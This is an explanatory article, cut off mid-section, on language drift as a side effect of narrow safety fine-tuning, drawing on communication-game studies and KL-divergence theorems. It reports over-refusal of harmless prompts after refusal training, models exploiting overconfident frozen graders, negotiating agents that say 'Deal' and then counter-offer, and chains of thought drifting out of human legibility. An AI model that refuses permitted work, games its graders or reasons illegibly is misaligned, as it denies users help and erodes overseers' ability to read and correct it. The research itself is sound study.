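# Language drift as a hidden cost of narrow safety fine-tuning

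## What are language drift and narrow safety fine-tuning?

Language drift is a shift in a language model's use of language away from human usage, as a side effect of training for something else. In machine learning, the term comes mostly from research on communicating agents, which are programs that start out with ordinary English and are rewarded for solving a task together. They can end up exchanging messages that people cannot follow. Narrow safety fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, using a small set of examples or a reward, that targets one safety behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. It often has side effects: some models get worse at mathematics, and some refuse harmless questions. One hypothesis is that these side effects are partly language drift, with the same causes as in the communicating agents.

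### Models, imitation and reward

A language model is a probability distribution over text. Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the start of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along a passage gives the probability of the whole passage. A high probability means that the passage is typical of what people write, so a common mistake can be more probable than a rarely stated truth. Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that a high probability does not mean a passage is correct, because nothing in the training objective refers to the world.

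Developers first fit this distribution to a very large body of text. The training that follows is called post-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three kinds of training: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. SFT trains the model to imitate example answers by raising the probability of every token in them.

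A task reward works differently, since it scores only the outcome. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, analyse the simplest case, a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer. Call the question x, the chain of thought z and the correct answer y. The expected reward on that question is then

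π(y | x) = Σ_z π(z | x) · π(y | x, z),

the probability of reaching the correct answer, summed over every chain of thought that might come before it. A chain in clear English and a chain of gibberish earn exactly the same if the same answer follows.

Developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning, called the reference model, so they can see what fine-tuning changed. Several anchoring methods also use this copy during training to keep the model's behaviour close to what it was.

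### Three forms of safety fine-tuning

The simplest form of narrow safety fine-tuning trains a model to imitate refusals. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called DirectRefusal, which pairs harmful questions with refusals and puts the same short thought, "I should not answer this question!", before each refusal. They trained 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on 1,000 of these examples for five epochs.

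Another approach trains the model to reason about a written safety policy. In OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), a model receives a request with the relevant policy text and writes out reasoning that refers to the policy. The developers then delete the policy from the prompt and fine-tune on what remains, so the model has to learn both the rules and how to apply them. Reinforcement learning follows, with rewards from a grader model that can read the policy. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) built *STAR-1*, an open dataset, on the same principle. They gathered about 530,000 harmful instructions, removed near-duplicates to leave 41,000, wrote a policy for each of eight categories of harm, and had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 work through the requests. After strict filtering they kept 1,000 examples, which they used for SFT without reinforcement learning.

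These recipes differ in how much of the reasoning they specify. DirectRefusal specifies all of it, in one sentence. SafeChain, a dataset of long chains of thought copied from a larger model, also specifies all of it, but the text varies with the question. According to *ThinkSafe* (2026), SafePath inserts only an opening cue about safety and leaves the rest of the reasoning free. This difference matters for language drift because training affects the text that its examples specify and the text that they leave open in different ways.

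The remaining form works on representations, the lists of numbers into which a network turns its inputs. Inputs with similar meanings get similar numbers. This form is usually applied to CLIP, a model that places images and captions in one shared space. *Safe-CLIP* (2023) fine-tunes CLIP so that unsafe captions and images land near safe ones, while other terms in the training loss are meant to preserve the rest of the space. A poorly matched safe target can remove harmless content too. *SafeR-CLIP* (Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a caption about a deadly-looking gun on a table next to a child, which is paired with a safe caption about a cake on a table next to fruit. A model that learns this pairing drops the gun from its representation of the caption, as intended, but also drops the child. Because CLIP doesn't generate text, experiments on it can reveal damage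 to meaning but not to fluency.

This fine-tuning is narrow because the training signal covers only a small part of the model's behaviour. Every question in DirectRefusal is harmful, as is every question in the 1,000-example sample of SafeChain that Huang and colleagues used. STAR-1 covers a diverse range of harmful requests, but it has no examples of explaining a recipe or solving an equation. Yet the training updates the same weights that the model uses for those tasks. Some methods are less narrow, and *Safety for Whom?* (2026) notes that SafePath mixes in harmless data. OpenAI's procedure has a narrow aim, but a company's full training run is very different from SFT on 1,000 examples, so results from one may not apply to the other.

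### Language drift and its three kinds

Linguists wrote about drift long before computer scientists did. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023) traces the idea to Edward Sapir, who described change in human languages as a cumulative shift in some direction. This shift does little harm among people because the speakers of a language change how they use it more or less together, but when a model's language drifts, its human readers' language does not change with it.

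In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) distinguished three kinds of drift. They used a game in which a speaker describes one of two pictures and a listener has to pick the one described. The table illustrates all three kinds with an invented sentence.

| Kind | What the speaker writes | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| No drift | The girl is holding a red umbrella. | Nothing. |
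| Structural drift | Girl girl holding red red umbrella umbrella. | The grammar and fluency have gone, though a reader might still guess the subject. |
| Semantic drift | The girl is holding a red ladder. | The sentence is fluent, but the speaker now uses "ladder" for umbrellas. |
| Pragmatic drift | The girl is holding a red umbrella. | Both pictures show this. The trained listener takes the sentence to mean the picture with the darker sky, and a person can only guess. |

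Pragmatic drift is the hardest kind to detect because nothing is wrong with the sentence itself. Finding it requires knowing both how a person would read the message and how the trained partner reads it. It also carries over least easily from the games to safety fine-tuning, because it depends on a partner, and a model that learns from written refusals has no listener training alongside it.

A mild everyday case of language drift is "Claudish", a nickname for the house style of Anthropic's Claude models. Sullivan and Koller quote the sentence "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which in plain English is "Only owners can merge". Other authors use the term "language drift" more loosely. *Embedding Consistency Regulation for Persistent Semantic Routing in Compact Language Models* (2026), for instance, applies it to multilingual text generation. Sullivan and Koller doubt that switching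 between languages is always drift in their sense, since bilingual people do it too.

### KL divergence and its two directions

The usual way to put a number on such changes is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions p and q,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) · ln( p(x) / q(x) ).

The KL divergence of p from q is the average, over outcomes drawn from p, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each outcome is under p than under q. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

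Suppose a model can open its reply in just two ways, with "Sorry" or with "Sure". The fine-tuned model p chooses them with probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and the reference model q with (0.5, 0.5). Then

KL(p‖q) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

KL(q‖p) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51

The gap widens as the change gets more extreme. If the fine-tuned model says "Sure" only once in a thousand replies, KL(p‖q) rises to about 0.69, its maximum here, while KL(q‖p) reaches 2.76 and has no upper limit. KL(q‖p) averages over the reference model's replies, so it rises steeply when the fine-tuned model rarely produces replies that were common before. KL(p‖q) averages over the fine-tuned model's replies, so it rises when the reference model would hardly ever have produced them.

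Sullivan and Koller define the amount of language drift as KL(human‖model), averaged over prompts. This measure is sensitive to the loss of ordinary language but fairly insensitive to occasional oddities. For example, if a model writes like a person except that 5% of its output consists of strange phrases that people produce one time in a million, KL(human‖model) is only about 0.05, while KL(model‖human) is about 0.49. The definition is also wider than the everyday idea of drift, because it covers answers as well as wording. A model that is right where people are usually wrong has moved away from the human distribution, even if every sentence is plain English. Nobody can compute this measure, since nobody has the human distribution, so as a stand-in Sullivan and Koller tested how well other models could guess the final answer from part of the chain of thought.

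The direction of the KL divergence matters for training too. SFT amounts to minimising KL(data‖model), a standard result that Aboulalaâ derives, and *Retaining by Doing* (2025) associates reward training with the opposite direction. In simulations with simple bell-shaped distributions, the paper found that the SFT direction forgot less when the model could have only one peak. With several peaks, which is closer to a real language model, the reward direction forgot less. Only the single-peak result matches the common intuition that SFT should forget less because it makes a model cover everything in the data, while reward training lets it settle on one region that scores well.

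*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows, for mixtures of such distributions, that minimising KL(data‖model) on only some behaviours reduces the weight of all the others to zero at the optimum. If this held exactly for a language model, training only on refusals would produce a model that can only refuse. Actual fine-tuning makes a few passes over the data and stops well before the optimum, so the result is better read as the direction in which training pushes the model than as a forecast.

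### Why the damage can stay hidden

Huang and colleagues put 1,000 harmful questions to each model, had an automatic moderation model judge the replies, and reported the percentage of harmful ones as the harmful score. Wang and colleagues used a similar method, averaging safe and unsafe labels into a safety rate. After training on DirectRefusal, the harmful score of one reasoning model, s1.1-32B, fell from 60.4 to 0.8. But a clear refusal, a refusal of something the user never asked for, and a string of repeated words can all count as harmless. The score doesn't measure wording or meaning, so it can hide damage to either that someone reading the replies may see at once.

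However, wording can affect the scores that automatic judges give. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, fine-tuned a small multilingual model on harmless instructions and found that a safety classifier then flagged 5.5 percentage points more of its Korean answers to harmless prompts. They suggest that the classifier reacts partly to how the model answers. A safety score alone cannot show whether a change in style caused it to rise or fall.

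### Loss of ability and safety drift

Language drift is different from a general loss of ability, though the two are easy to confuse. DirectRefusal training nearly eliminated harmful answers from s1.1-32B but also cut its average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks from 63.4% to 32.5%, a loss Huang and colleagues call the safety tax. Those benchmarks score final answers, so the drop is not in itself evidence of language drift. In one of their examples, the original model was asked for the Spanish "f word" and found one after long reasoning. After training on SafeChain, it reasoned just as fluently but wrongly concluded that no direct equivalent starting with f exists. This would be semantic drift only if the model had begun to use some word consistently for the wrong thing, which a single mistake cannot show. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, is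 also a separate problem, since a needless refusal can be well written. *ThinkSafe* reports that a small model trained on DirectRefusal refused 83.6% of the harmless prompts in one test.

The concern about narrow safety fine-tuning is that safety data damages a model's language. The reverse problem, in which later fine-tuning weakens safety, is usually called "safety drift". *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model adapted to medical or legal text, for example, can comply with requests that the original refused, even when the training data contains no harmful examples. Nikkumbh and colleagues trained a model on 1,800 harmless examples and found that the share of its Korean replies to harmful prompts flagged by a classifier rose from 5.2% to 17.9%. Three native readers who did not know which model had written each answer also found a rise, roughly 40% to 75% as large.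 Both problems may occur because training on a small dataset disturbs whatever the dataset leaves out. Even so, evidence that a method restores lost refusals does not show that it protects wording or meaning.

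## Why do agents rewarded for a task stop using ordinary language?

Most of the evidence that task rewards cause language drift comes from communication games. Researchers trained small networks to write like people, then rewarded them for the outcome of a shared task, and compared their messages before and after the reward training.

### Negotiating agents

In a well-known early case, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook (*Deal or No Deal?*, 2017) built agents that bargain over books, hats and balls. Each agent had its own private values for the items, totalling 10 points, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. The researchers collected 5,808 negotiations between people and trained a network to imitate them. They then had it practise against a copy of itself and rewarded it for the points it won.

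When they updated both copies, the messages moved away from English. According to Facebook's *Deal or no deal training AI bots to negotiate*, the agents "developed their own language for negotiating". WTOP's *No, Facebook did not shut down AI program for getting too smart* (2017), which corrected a rumour, prints a sample in which one bot writes "i can i i everything else" and the other answers "Balls have zero to me to me to me", then keeps repeating the last two words. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, explained that they had not included a reward for speaking the way a normal person would.

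For their published agents, Lewis and colleagues froze the partner and inserted one imitation update after every four reward updates. This kept the agents close to English. Their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts human messages, rose only from 5.47 to 5.86, and Lewis and colleagues warn that this rise may reflect different bargaining decisions rather than worse language. *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication* (2020) and *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) later explored other ways to combine imitation with task training.

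In a subtler change, agents that combined reward training with simulated look-ahead often opened a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated their human partners. Lewis and colleagues suggest the agents had learned that such an opening helps an offer succeed, because people in the human dialogues rarely kept bargaining after it. The phrase still worked on the simulated partner, but it no longer signaled the agreement a person would expect.

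The reward-trained agent's success with its training partner also carried over poorly to people. The version without look-ahead averaged 7.1 points when it played the imitation agent, which averaged 4.2. Against people, it averaged 4.3, less than the imitation agent's 4.7, because more people walked away without a deal.

### A translation game that measures drift

A negotiation has no single correct wording, so it is hard to tell drift from a new tactic. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, avoided this problem by turning translation into a game. One agent translates a French sentence into English, and a second agent, which sees only the English, translates it into German. The sentences are photo captions, and each has a human English version that the agents never see during the game. The researchers could therefore compare every English message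 with the human version.

Both agents began as ordinary translation models trained on TED talks. In the game, the first agent's reward was

R = log p_B(German | English message),

the log probability that the second agent, B, gave to the correct German sentence after reading the message. The second agent learned by imitation, raising the probability of the correct German given whatever message it received. The two agents therefore adapted to each other, and nothing in the training of either one compared the message with real English.

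Lee and colleagues scored both translations with BLEU, which measures how many of the short word sequences in a translation also occur in a human translation. Scores run from 0 to 100, with higher being better. The table gives averages over three runs for the rows in which both agents trained. The ranges cover four language models trained on different texts.

| What trained, and on what reward | English BLEU | German BLEU |
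|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second agent only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both agents, task reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, with an image reward | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both, with a language-model reward | 21.63–25.05 | 26.88–27.67 |
| Both, with both extra rewards | 23.65–26.24 | 27.82–28.08 |

With the task reward alone, German BLEU rose by about 8 points while English BLEU fell by almost 15. Most of the German gain did not depend on the drift. When Lee and colleagues froze the first agent, so that its English could not change, and trained only the second, German BLEU still rose by 6 points. Much of that gain probably came from the second agent adapting to photo captions after learning from TED talks. Training the first agent as well added only about 2 points.

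The first agent's messages show structural drift. A person had put one caption into English as "an old man wearing a black jacket is looking on the table". The agent wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" five more times. The word "man" is missing, yet the second agent produced a fluent German sentence about an older man in a black shirt looking at the table. The first agent gained nothing by ending a message, so it tended to keep sending the same word, and Lee and colleagues had to cap each message at the length of the French sentence.

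The agents' language also showed semantic drift. In one run, they used "punk" to mean "child". The model wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions where the human English had "child", too often to be a slip. No training text connected the two words, so the agents must have settled on the new meaning during the game.

### What the extra rewards restored

Lee and colleagues first tried to fix the drift by rewarding messages for being plausible English. They took a separate language model trained on ordinary text and added its log probability for each message, multiplied by a weight, to the reward. This recovered most of the lost English BLEU score. Language models trained on image captions did better than one trained on Wikipedia articles, whose style is less like the game's.

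But a plausible sentence can still have the wrong meaning. In an example invented by Lee and colleagues, the intended message is "2 elephants and 1 lion", but a language model would also give a high score to "democracy is a political system". The second remedy, which they call visual grounding, therefore tied the message to the photograph. A separate model, trained to match pictures with captions, scored how well the message fitted the picture, and this score also became part of the reward. On its own, visual grounding raised English BLEU only from 12.38 to 14.20, but on top of the language-model reward it added between 1 and 2 points.

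The two rewards affected the agent's word choice differently. Lee and colleagues measured this by taking words from human English translations of TED talks and counting how often the agent produced the same words.

| Word type | Task reward only | With language-model reward | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to" | 22% | 55% | 62% |
| Full stop | 36% | 84% | 88% |
| Nouns | 38% | 39% | 43% |
| Verbs | 17% | 18% | 26% |
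| Adjectives | 32% | 21% | 33% |

The language-model reward restored the grammar but almost none of the content, and it made the agents drop adjectives. In the example above, the agent trained with this reward described an old man "in a jacket" but omitted that the jacket was black. The agent trained with both rewards wrote "an old man in a black jacket looking on the table", and the German translation also included the colour.

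Word frequencies changed in a similar way. With the task reward alone, the agents underused the most common English words and used a slightly larger vocabulary than before. But they repeated themselves more within each message, and the proportion of distinct tokens in a message fell from 87% to 65%. The language-model reward pushed the agents too far the other way, so that they overused common tokens, including quotation marks, which are frequent in the text that language models learn from but rare in photo captions. With both rewards, the frequencies came closest to what they had been before the game.

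Agents trained with only the language-model reward wrote messages that were slightly more probable under a language model, but further from the human translations, than those of agents trained with both rewards. Measuring drift by fluency alone would therefore have ranked the two groups in the wrong order.

The agents that kept closest to English were also the best at the task. German BLEU reached about 28 with both rewards, compared with 24.51 without them and 30.73 for a model trained to translate directly from French to German. The agents clearly did not have to drift to do well here. This does not show that preventing drift never hurts performance, because the extra rewards also gave the agents outside knowledge about captions and pictures. But knowledge of captions cannot explain all of the improvement, since the language model trained on Wikipedia articles also raised German BLEU, to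 26.88.

Lee and colleagues think the constraints help by narrowing the search. A vocabulary of about 20,000 tokens allows more than 10^51 12-token messages, and trial and error can explore only a tiny fraction of them. English also had an advantage in this game because the second agent could already read it.

### Four ways to train a speaker

In the translation game, only the second agent had to understand the messages. Lazaridou and colleagues tested messages on people, using a picture-guessing game. Both players see the same two cartoon scenes, but only the speaker knows which is the target. They receive a reward of 1 if the listener picks the target and −1 if not. When human speakers chose the most distinctive of several human-written captions, human listeners picked the right scene 97% of the time on the harder pairs.

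All of the main speakers started from a captioner, a network trained to describe a single picture in English. They differed in what the reward could change:

- Reward fine-tuning updated the captioner's own weights to earn more reward.
- Another version added a KL penalty for departing from the original captioner's word probabilities.
- Multi-task training also updated the captioner's weights, but it went on imitating human captions at the same time.
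- Reranking left the captioner frozen. The captioner proposed 20 captions, and a small additional module learned which one to send.

Lazaridou and colleagues measured structural drift by the log probability of the message under an ordinary language model, and semantic drift by its log probability under a model also given the target picture. Lower values mean more drift on both measures. They estimated pragmatic drift roughly, as the gap in success between the listener trained with the speaker and human listeners. The table gives results for the harder pairs, with 400 human judgements per speaker.

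| Speaker | Structural measure | Semantic measure | Trained listener | Human listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioner, no reward | −8.63 | −7.72 | 77% | 78% |
| Reward fine-tuning | −442.00 | −279.55 | 82% | 62% |
| Reward fine-tuning with KL penalty | −11.75 | −10.78 | 79% | 69% |
| Multi-task, weak imitation | −18.08 | −19.67 | 94% | 71% |
| Multi-task, strong imitation | −10.68 | −10.64 | 90% | 69% |
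| Frozen captioner with best reranker | −10.02 | −8.59 | 83% | 86% |

After reward fine-tuning without a KL penalty, the speaker no longer produced ordinary language. One message begins "it is camping camping" and continues in the same way. The value of −442 partly reflects message length, because every extra word lowers the total, but the messages also shared no three-word sequences with human captions. The KL penalty prevented nearly all of this damage, but people still understood the penalised speaker less well than the original captioner, which had no reward training and could not take the second picture into account.

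Every other speaker whose captioning weights the reward had changed also did better with its own listener than the captioner did with its listener, while people did worse than with the captioner. Small differences call for caution because people judged the fine-tuned and multi-task speakers in a different session from the captioner and the rerankers. But the change of session is unlikely to explain a fall from 78% to 62%.

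Multi-task training shows that a good drift score guarantees neither fluent language nor greater success with people. When Lazaridou and colleagues increased the weight on imitation tenfold, the structural measure improved from −18.08 to −10.68 and the semantic measure improved even more, but human success stayed at about 70%. With weak imitation, the speaker wrote sentences such as "mike is jenny on the the tent". Because such messages contain many of the right words, this speaker still equalled or beat nearly all the others on the simplest overlap measure, the share of single words that also occur in human captions.

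Only the rerankers did better than the captioner with human listeners. The best reranker estimates how a listener would respond to each proposed caption and weighs this against the probability the captioner gave it. Because the captioner was frozen, the reward could not damage its grammar, but it could still shift the meanings of words. Another reranker, which ignored the captioner's probabilities, chose "the tent is in the tree" for a scene with the tent on the ground. Lazaridou and colleagues interpret this as using "tree" to mean the ground. A frozen model produces some false sentences among its 20 proposals, and a reranker can learn to choose them if the listener responds well. The method also needs at least one suitable proposal, so Lazaridou and colleagues expect it to do badly with a general language model, whose proposals may not fit the situation.

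### Drift without a wrong word

To test whether pragmatic drift can occur by itself, Lazaridou and colleagues gave a reranker only captions that people had written about the target picture, so every message it could send was fluent and true. They trained it with a joint listener, which learns alongside the speaker, and let the reward change more of the two networks in each successive version.

As more of the agents' weights were allowed to change, the agents understood each other better, but people understood the speaker slightly worse. When only the reranker's weights changed in the speaker, the joint listener succeeded 88% of the time and people 92%. When the speaker's vision network could change too, the figures were 92% and 90%. When both agents' vision networks could change, they were 96% and 88%.

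One message was "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. A person could only guess which picture it meant, but the trained listener chose correctly. It may have learned that this speaker uses the sentence for a yellow hat, or for a picture with darker pixels. People also form private agreements like this, and Brandizzi treats such mutual adaptation as common to language drift in machines and change in human languages. Unlike the agents, though, people can usually explain what they mean to an outsider who asks.

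The most extreme case was a pair of agents that never learned English. They invented a code from 100 arbitrary symbols and succeeded 98% of the time on the harder pairs, better than any other agents in the main comparison. Human listeners scored 50%, the same as guessing.

### What a frozen listener prevents

If the trouble comes from two agents adapting to each other, freezing the listener should help. Lazaridou and colleagues tested this with a listener trained beforehand on distinctive human captions, and it helped only some speakers. Human success rose from 69% to 75% for reward fine-tuning with a KL penalty and from 81% to 86% for the weaker reranker, but it hardly changed for the best reranker and fell from 71% to 68% for multi-task training.

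One reason is that a frozen listener may respond confidently to nonsense. *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2021) trained speakers to describe coloured shapes to a frozen listener, which chose among three pictures. Speakers limited to the 15 tokens in the game's own captions succeeded 80% of the time with listeners they hadn't trained with. Speakers that could use the roughly 51,000 tokens of the GPT-2 language model succeeded 98% of the time with their own listener but only 37% with new ones, where guessing would give 33%. Only 1% of the tokens they used came from the game's captions.

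Wang and colleagues traced this failure to the listener's overconfidence. The listener gave firm answers even to strings unlike its training data, and the speaker found strings that happened to produce the right answer. They then used the average of 30 listeners trained on different data. Nonsense earned less reward because these listeners disagreed about strange sentences, though they agreed about normal ones. The share of tokens from the game's captions rose to 48%, and speakers succeeded with new listeners almost as often as in training. Because these speakers learned only from the listener's choices and didn't start out fluent in English, the experiment is better evidence of what a frozen listener will accept than of how far a fluent speaker would drift.

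A broadly trained listener can even improve a speaker. In *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023) rewarded a captioner when a frozen CLIP model could use its caption to pick the right picture out of 100. The captioner had first learned from descriptions attached to web images, which were often uninformative. After reward training, its captions were much less like those descriptions, and a standard similarity score fell from 87 to 55. For one picture, the web description and the original caption were both "digital art selected for the #", while the reward-trained model wrote "a boy in a pond with a lot of stars".

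People identified pictures better from the new captions than from the original captioner's or from human-written web descriptions. On a different dataset of ordinary photographs, the new captions were also closer to what people had written. The captioner had moved away from one kind of human text and towards plainer description, which hardly counts as language drift. Dessì and colleagues used neither a KL penalty nor continued imitation. Their listener was trained on 400 million captioned images, and they updated the captioner in very small steps, but the experiment does not show which of these kept the language readable. The results also show that distance from a reference text is a poor measure of harm when the reference text is low quality.

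### What the reward leaves free

All these results fit a simple mechanism. A task reward depends on a message only through the listener's response. If the listener is equally likely to respond correctly to two messages, both earn the same reward, even if one looks strange to a person. The reward therefore preserves whatever the listener needs, but grammar, word order, length and the usual meanings of words can change wherever the listener can do without them.

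Message length is a clear example. People shorten their descriptions when they talk about the same thing repeatedly, because speaking takes effort. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) compares speakers rewarded for success alone with speakers also penalized for length. The first group learned to reuse words that had worked, but repeated whole messages without shortening them. The second group dropped unnecessary details in later turns and still succeeded.

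The learning rule partly explains why the agents' language changes. Lewis et al., Lee et al. and Lazaridou et al. all used REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes every word of a message more probable if the message earns more than expected. Because it does not separate the words that helped from those that didn't, an odd word in a successful message can spread if it does no harm. Agents also tend towards informative words. Lee et al. suggest that their agents neglected common words because these do little to distinguish one sentence from another.

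A listener that is still learning can then make an accident permanent. Lee and colleagues did not trace how "punk" came to mean "child", but under their training procedure it could have happened this way. The first agent happens to write "punk" in a message about a child. The second agent, which learns from the correct German sentence, becomes slightly more likely to translate "punk" as "Kind", the German for "child". The next message with "punk" gets a slightly higher reward, so the first agent uses the word more often. After enough rounds "punk" works as well as "child", and the task reward does not push the agents back to the ordinary word. A language-model reward gives odd sentences a lower score, and an image reward does the same for descriptions that don't match the picture, but neither would have penalized "Mike has a hat".

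Sullivan and Koller argue that the same mechanism operates in today's reasoning models, and they prove that rewarding correct answers does not limit how far the chain of thought can drift. The same model writes and reads the chain of thought, so the writer and the reader change together at every update.

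## Does safety fine-tuning create the same conditions?

Some safety fine-tuning looks a lot like a communication game, with the model as the speaker and a safety classifier as the listener. In one experiment in *ThinkSafe*, a small reasoning model, Qwen3-0.6B, replies to harmful and harmless prompts, and the classifier scores each reply between 0 and 1. The model receives that score as a reward, along with a second reward for using the right format.

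| Part | Communication game | Safety training with a reward | SFT on safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | Speaker | The model | The model |
| Text | Message | Answer, chain of thought or both | Answer and chain of thought from a dataset |
| Reader | Listener, often still learning | Grader or classifier, usually frozen | None |
| Training signal | Success at the task | Safety score | Probability of the example text |

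The last column shows the biggest problem with the comparison, which is that DirectRefusal, SafeChain and STAR-1 are all datasets for imitation. SFT scores every token of its examples, so unlike a task reward, it does not treat two wordings as equal. If SFT damages language, the cause must be the examples or a side effect on text that they do not cover.

Even when safety fine-tuning uses a reward, the grader is usually frozen. In the translation game, "punk" could come to mean "child" only because the second agent was learning too. A frozen classifier can't learn a new meaning, but it can still give confident outputs for strange text, as the frozen listeners in the coloured-shapes game did, and a model can learn to exploit that.

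The listener had to identify one picture or translate a whole sentence, so the message had to carry some content. A safety classifier only checks whether a reply is harmless, and one stock refusal can pass that check for every harmful prompt. Training on a safety score alone should therefore preserve even less of the content than training on the game rewards did.

The chain of thought is a closer match to the games, because the model both writes and reads it. Sullivan and Koller checked that their models used the chains they wrote. When they replaced a chain with one of similar length from another question, the model's original answer became much less probable. But the chain is free to change only if the reward doesn't score it. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) trained models for safety with a reward that scored the chain and the answer together.

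### Three theorems about drift

Sullivan and Koller compare reward training and SFT mathematically, using their KL measure of drift. With P for human language, π for the model, z for a chain of thought and y for an answer, the measure is

LD(π) = E_x [ KL( P(z, y | x) ‖ π(z, y | x) ) ],

averaged over the prompts x that people write. They describe training only by its results. A reward-training run is any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls, and an SFT run is any sequence whose fit to the dataset never gets worse. They prove three theorems:

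- **Theorem 1.** Reward training sets no limit on drift. Over all possible runs from a given starting model, sup LD(π) = ∞.
- **Theorem 2.** SFT does set a limit. For a given starting model and dataset there is a finite number γ such that LD(π) ≤ γ for every run.
- **Theorem 3.** Any limit on drift also limits reward. For every limit ε there is a larger limit δ that allows a higher maximum expected reward.

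The proof of Theorem 1 imagines a model π* that always writes the chain of thought people are least likely to write, then gives the correct answer. Mixing it with the starting model π₀ gives

π_n = (1/(n+1)) · π₀ + (n/(n+1)) · π*.

As n grows, the reward never falls, but the probability of every ordinary chain approaches zero, so drift grows without limit. Real training has no particular reason to follow this path. Sullivan and Koller point out that the theorem shows that reward training permits drift, not that it causes it.

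Theorem 2 rests on splitting the drift in two. If D is the distribution that the SFT examples come from, then for each prompt

KL(P‖π) = KL(P‖D) + E_P[ ln(D/π) ].

The first term is the distance from human language to the dataset, which training cannot change. The second term depends on how well the model fits the dataset, and the starting model's fit sets its upper limit. A model that learned the dataset perfectly would have a drift of KL(P‖D). SFT therefore moves a model's language towards the dataset, whatever the dataset is like.

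For narrow safety data, this limit may be too high to mean much. The formula for γ includes the largest ratio between how often people write a prompt and how often it would appear in the dataset. Suppose people ask for a certain recipe once in a million prompts, but the distribution behind a set of harmful questions would produce that request once in 10^20. The whole limit is then multiplied by a ratio of 10^14. If the dataset's distribution excludes the request, the theorem does not apply, because it assumes that every text has some chance of appearing.

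In practice, SFT can change a model a great deal. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) describes training an already capable model on plain question-answer pairs. The model's behaviour moved steadily further from the reference model's, and its reasoning scores kept falling. This drift was measured against the reference model, not against human language.

### Free to drift, or pushed?

A reward that ignores wording leaves it free to change but doesn't necessarily push it in any direction. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a simple classifier that can express each answer in several ways, such as "4", "four" or "The answer is 4". The reward depends only on whether the answer is right. The SFT teacher always gives the right answer but uses some wordings more often than others.

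If the classifier starts out scoring all wordings of an answer equally, exact reward updates keep those scores equal. SFT instead raises the scores of the wordings the teacher uses most, and Liang and colleagues prove that this can cause errors on a task the classifier had already mastered. The classifier outputs the single wording with the highest score. If the teacher always words one answer the same way but varies the wording of the other, the fixed wording can score highest even on inputs where the other answer is correct.

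A stock refusal is an extreme case of fixed wording, so some over-refusal might arise this way. This is a conjecture, because the proof covers a small classifier with fixed input representations, not a language model.

The result for rewards also depends on the even start. The reward update for wording a is proportional to

π(a | x) · (R(a, x) − R̄(x)),

where R is its reward and R̄ is the average reward. If two wordings are equally correct, the one that is already more common gets the larger push. In a model that writes ordinary English, this usually favours ordinary English. But if the model almost never solves a problem, odd wording in its few successes can spread, as it could in the games.

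### Does high reward require strange language?

The proof of Theorem 3 starts from the model with the highest possible reward, which always gives the correct answer. People sometimes give wrong answers, and this model gives those answers zero probability, so its drift is infinite. That would be true even if it wrote perfect English, so the proof doesn't show that a model must give up readable language to perform at its best.

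A small example shows how little this has to do with wording. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time. A model gives a wrong answer with probability e, and whichever answer it gives, it writes exactly the reasoning that people write before that answer. Its drift on this question is

0.9 · ln(0.9/(1 − e)) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/e).

The model can reach 99% accuracy with very little drift, about 0.14. Drift rises to about 1.06 at one error in a million and is infinite at zero errors, but the reasoning never becomes harder to read. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that they have not established how quickly drift must rise with reward on real tasks.

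They also accept that the drift in Theorem 3 can come entirely from the answers, but argue that this still counts as a change in language. On a problem that people usually get wrong, human-like reasoning would lead to the wrong answer. If a model wrote that reasoning and then gave the right answer, its words would no longer mean what they normally do. But the model could reason correctly in plain English, and that also counts as drift under the formula.

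Sullivan and Koller have not tested Theorem 3 experimentally. In the translation game, rewards that kept messages close to English raised the task score.

The same problem arises with safety fine-tuning. People sometimes comply with harmful requests, so a model that never does has infinite drift by this definition, however well it writes its refusals. The measure does not distinguish the change that safety training is meant to produce from accidental damage to language.

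### Drift on unfamiliar tasks

Sullivan and Koller suspect that drift occurs mainly when a model has to discover new behaviour. They tested this on three small models (Llama, Gemma and Qwen, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters) using GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems with written solutions. They trained each model five times with a reward for correct answers and five times with SFT on the solutions.

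To measure legibility, they cut each chain of thought off at ten points and had three other language models predict the first model's final answer from the partial text, without the question. The last column of the table gives the legibility of the reward-trained models minus that of the SFT models, so a negative number means that reward training produced less legible chains than SFT did.

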